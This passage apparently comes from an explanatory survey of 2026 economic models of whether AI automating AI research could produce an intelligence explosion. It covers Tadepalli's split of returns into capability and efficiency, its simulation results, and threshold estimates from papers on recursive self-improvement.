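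The paper predicts that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in optimising inference or getting more out of an existing model, and less in designing new architectures. This is a reason to expect uneven acceleration. The 27-fold case in the opening example, in which only post-training research speeds up, may be closer to what happens at first than the 81-fold case. It would also be harder to sustain, because the slower kind of research would increasingly limit overall progress.

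### Models from 2026

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, some tasks always remain for people, though the share of such tasks keeps shrinking. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires returns above 1 for each, no matter how high the returns are for the other.

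Under the model's formulas, with its assumed elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, an AI that can do half of the tasks could make research at most about 6 times as productive, however many copies the company ran, because people would still have to do the rest. At 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times. But if the company's chips could run only enough copies to match its human staff, even an AI that could do every task would just double the output. Large gains therefore require both an AI that can do more of the tasks and inference efficient enough to run many copies of it.

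Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and its rate of progress is the largest source of uncertainty. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth.

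This makes the result very sensitive to the yearly estimates of software efficiency, which differ by a factor of ten or more. Tadepalli uses estimates of training efficiency, such as Ho and colleagues', but efficiency in the model means how efficiently AI researchers can be run. Better data on inference efficiency, separate from price cuts and new chips, might therefore change the answer. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high if either shortage is a serious bottleneck.

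*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much each gain in model ability speeds up research. For progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make research and development at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate is 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising recently. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point would multiply productivity by 3.3 each year, and 15% would multiply it by 7. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

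*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Progress amplifies itself when an improvement in AI's research ability adds more to future productivity than the growing difficulty of research takes away. The observed doubling of progress at Anthropic doesn't show that AI has crossed any of these thresholds, because they describe what would happen if compute and human staff were held fixed. No company has stopped adding compute or staff to test this.
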